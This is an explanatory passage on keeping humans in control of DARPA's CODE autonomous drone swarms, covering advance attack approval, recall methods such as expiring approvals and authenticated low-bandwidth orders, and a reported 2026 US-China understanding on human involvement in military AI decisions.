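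Advance approval seems adequate when a person has picked a specific military target, the approval lasts only minutes, and civilians are unlikely to be nearby, as with an enemy warship far out at sea. It seems inadequate for a target that appears unexpectedly near a town after an hour without contact, unless the recognition software is exceptionally reliable and the rules are very tight. CODE's intended targets included mobile missile launchers and ships, so its missions could have involved either situation.

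### Calling off an attack without a link

A commander who changes their mind must either reach the aircraft or have arranged beforehand for them to stop on their own. DARPA did not describe a recall procedure for CODE's aircraft. During the Phase 2 flights, people on the ground could still take over because the real control link stayed up and the F-box disconnected CODE if that link failed for too long. A fielded system could not use the same safeguard if it had to keep working through a real blackout.

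The simplest solution is an approval that expires. The aircraft might have permission to attack for 15 minutes after their last contact with the commander. After that, they could only search or fly back to where communications work. This requires a reliable clock but no radio message. An opponent could, however, jam the link for 16 minutes and then bring the launcher out.

A recall order could also get through when pictures can't, because it needs very little data. At the same power, a transmitter sending 100 bits per second puts 500 times as much energy into each bit as one sending 50,000. Signals weaken with the square of distance, so the slower one could reach about 22 times as far, given the same noise at the receiver and a clear line of sight. A 200-bit order would take two seconds to send at 100 bits per second. Strong jamming near the aircraft could still block it. The order would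 also need a code proving it was genuine, or an opponent could send the aircraft home.

Short links between neighboring aircraft are harder to jam than a long link to the commander, as Tousley also told Scharre. An aircraft near the edge of the group that received the recall could therefore relay it to the rest. But an isolated aircraft might miss the order and attack alone, so the group would still need expiring approvals as a backup.

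Recalling an aircraft after it has released a weapon may not stop the attack. If a missile flies for two minutes and can't receive messages, the recall has to reach the aircraft more than two minutes before impact.

### The 2026 understanding between the United States and China

On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports that Bessent counted this among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that "SI" should not be "autonomous for major military actions". "SI" is short for superintelligence and is the administration's term for advanced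 AI.

Faisal reports that Bessent was speaking to CNBC after returning from the talks in Shenzhen. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how the agreement will work, so Bessent's spoken summary is the best available guide to what it means.

Whether advance approval would satisfy that summary depends on what counts as a decision. If the decision is to launch the mission with certain rules, a person made it, and a CODE-like group could attack a pop-up target without further approval. If each attack is a separate decision, a person would have to be involved in each one, so approving a target type in advance would not be enough. Bessent's use of "always" and "any" supports the stricter reading, although his remark about major military actions seems to leave room for autonomy in smaller ones.

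"Major" would be difficult to apply. Destroying one missile battery is a small action in a large war, but the same attack during a crisis could start one. It is also unclear whether planning software like CODE's, which DARPA finished in 2019, would count as "SI".

Even a clear written rule would be hard to verify. If preset rules decided whether a fielded weapon waited for approval, as they did for plans in CODE's interface, the same aircraft could comply one day and not the next, and a foreign inspector could not tell by looking at it. The two governments could instead exchange information about their approval procedures or agree to record who authorized each attack, but those records would be useful only if each side trusted the other not to alter them.
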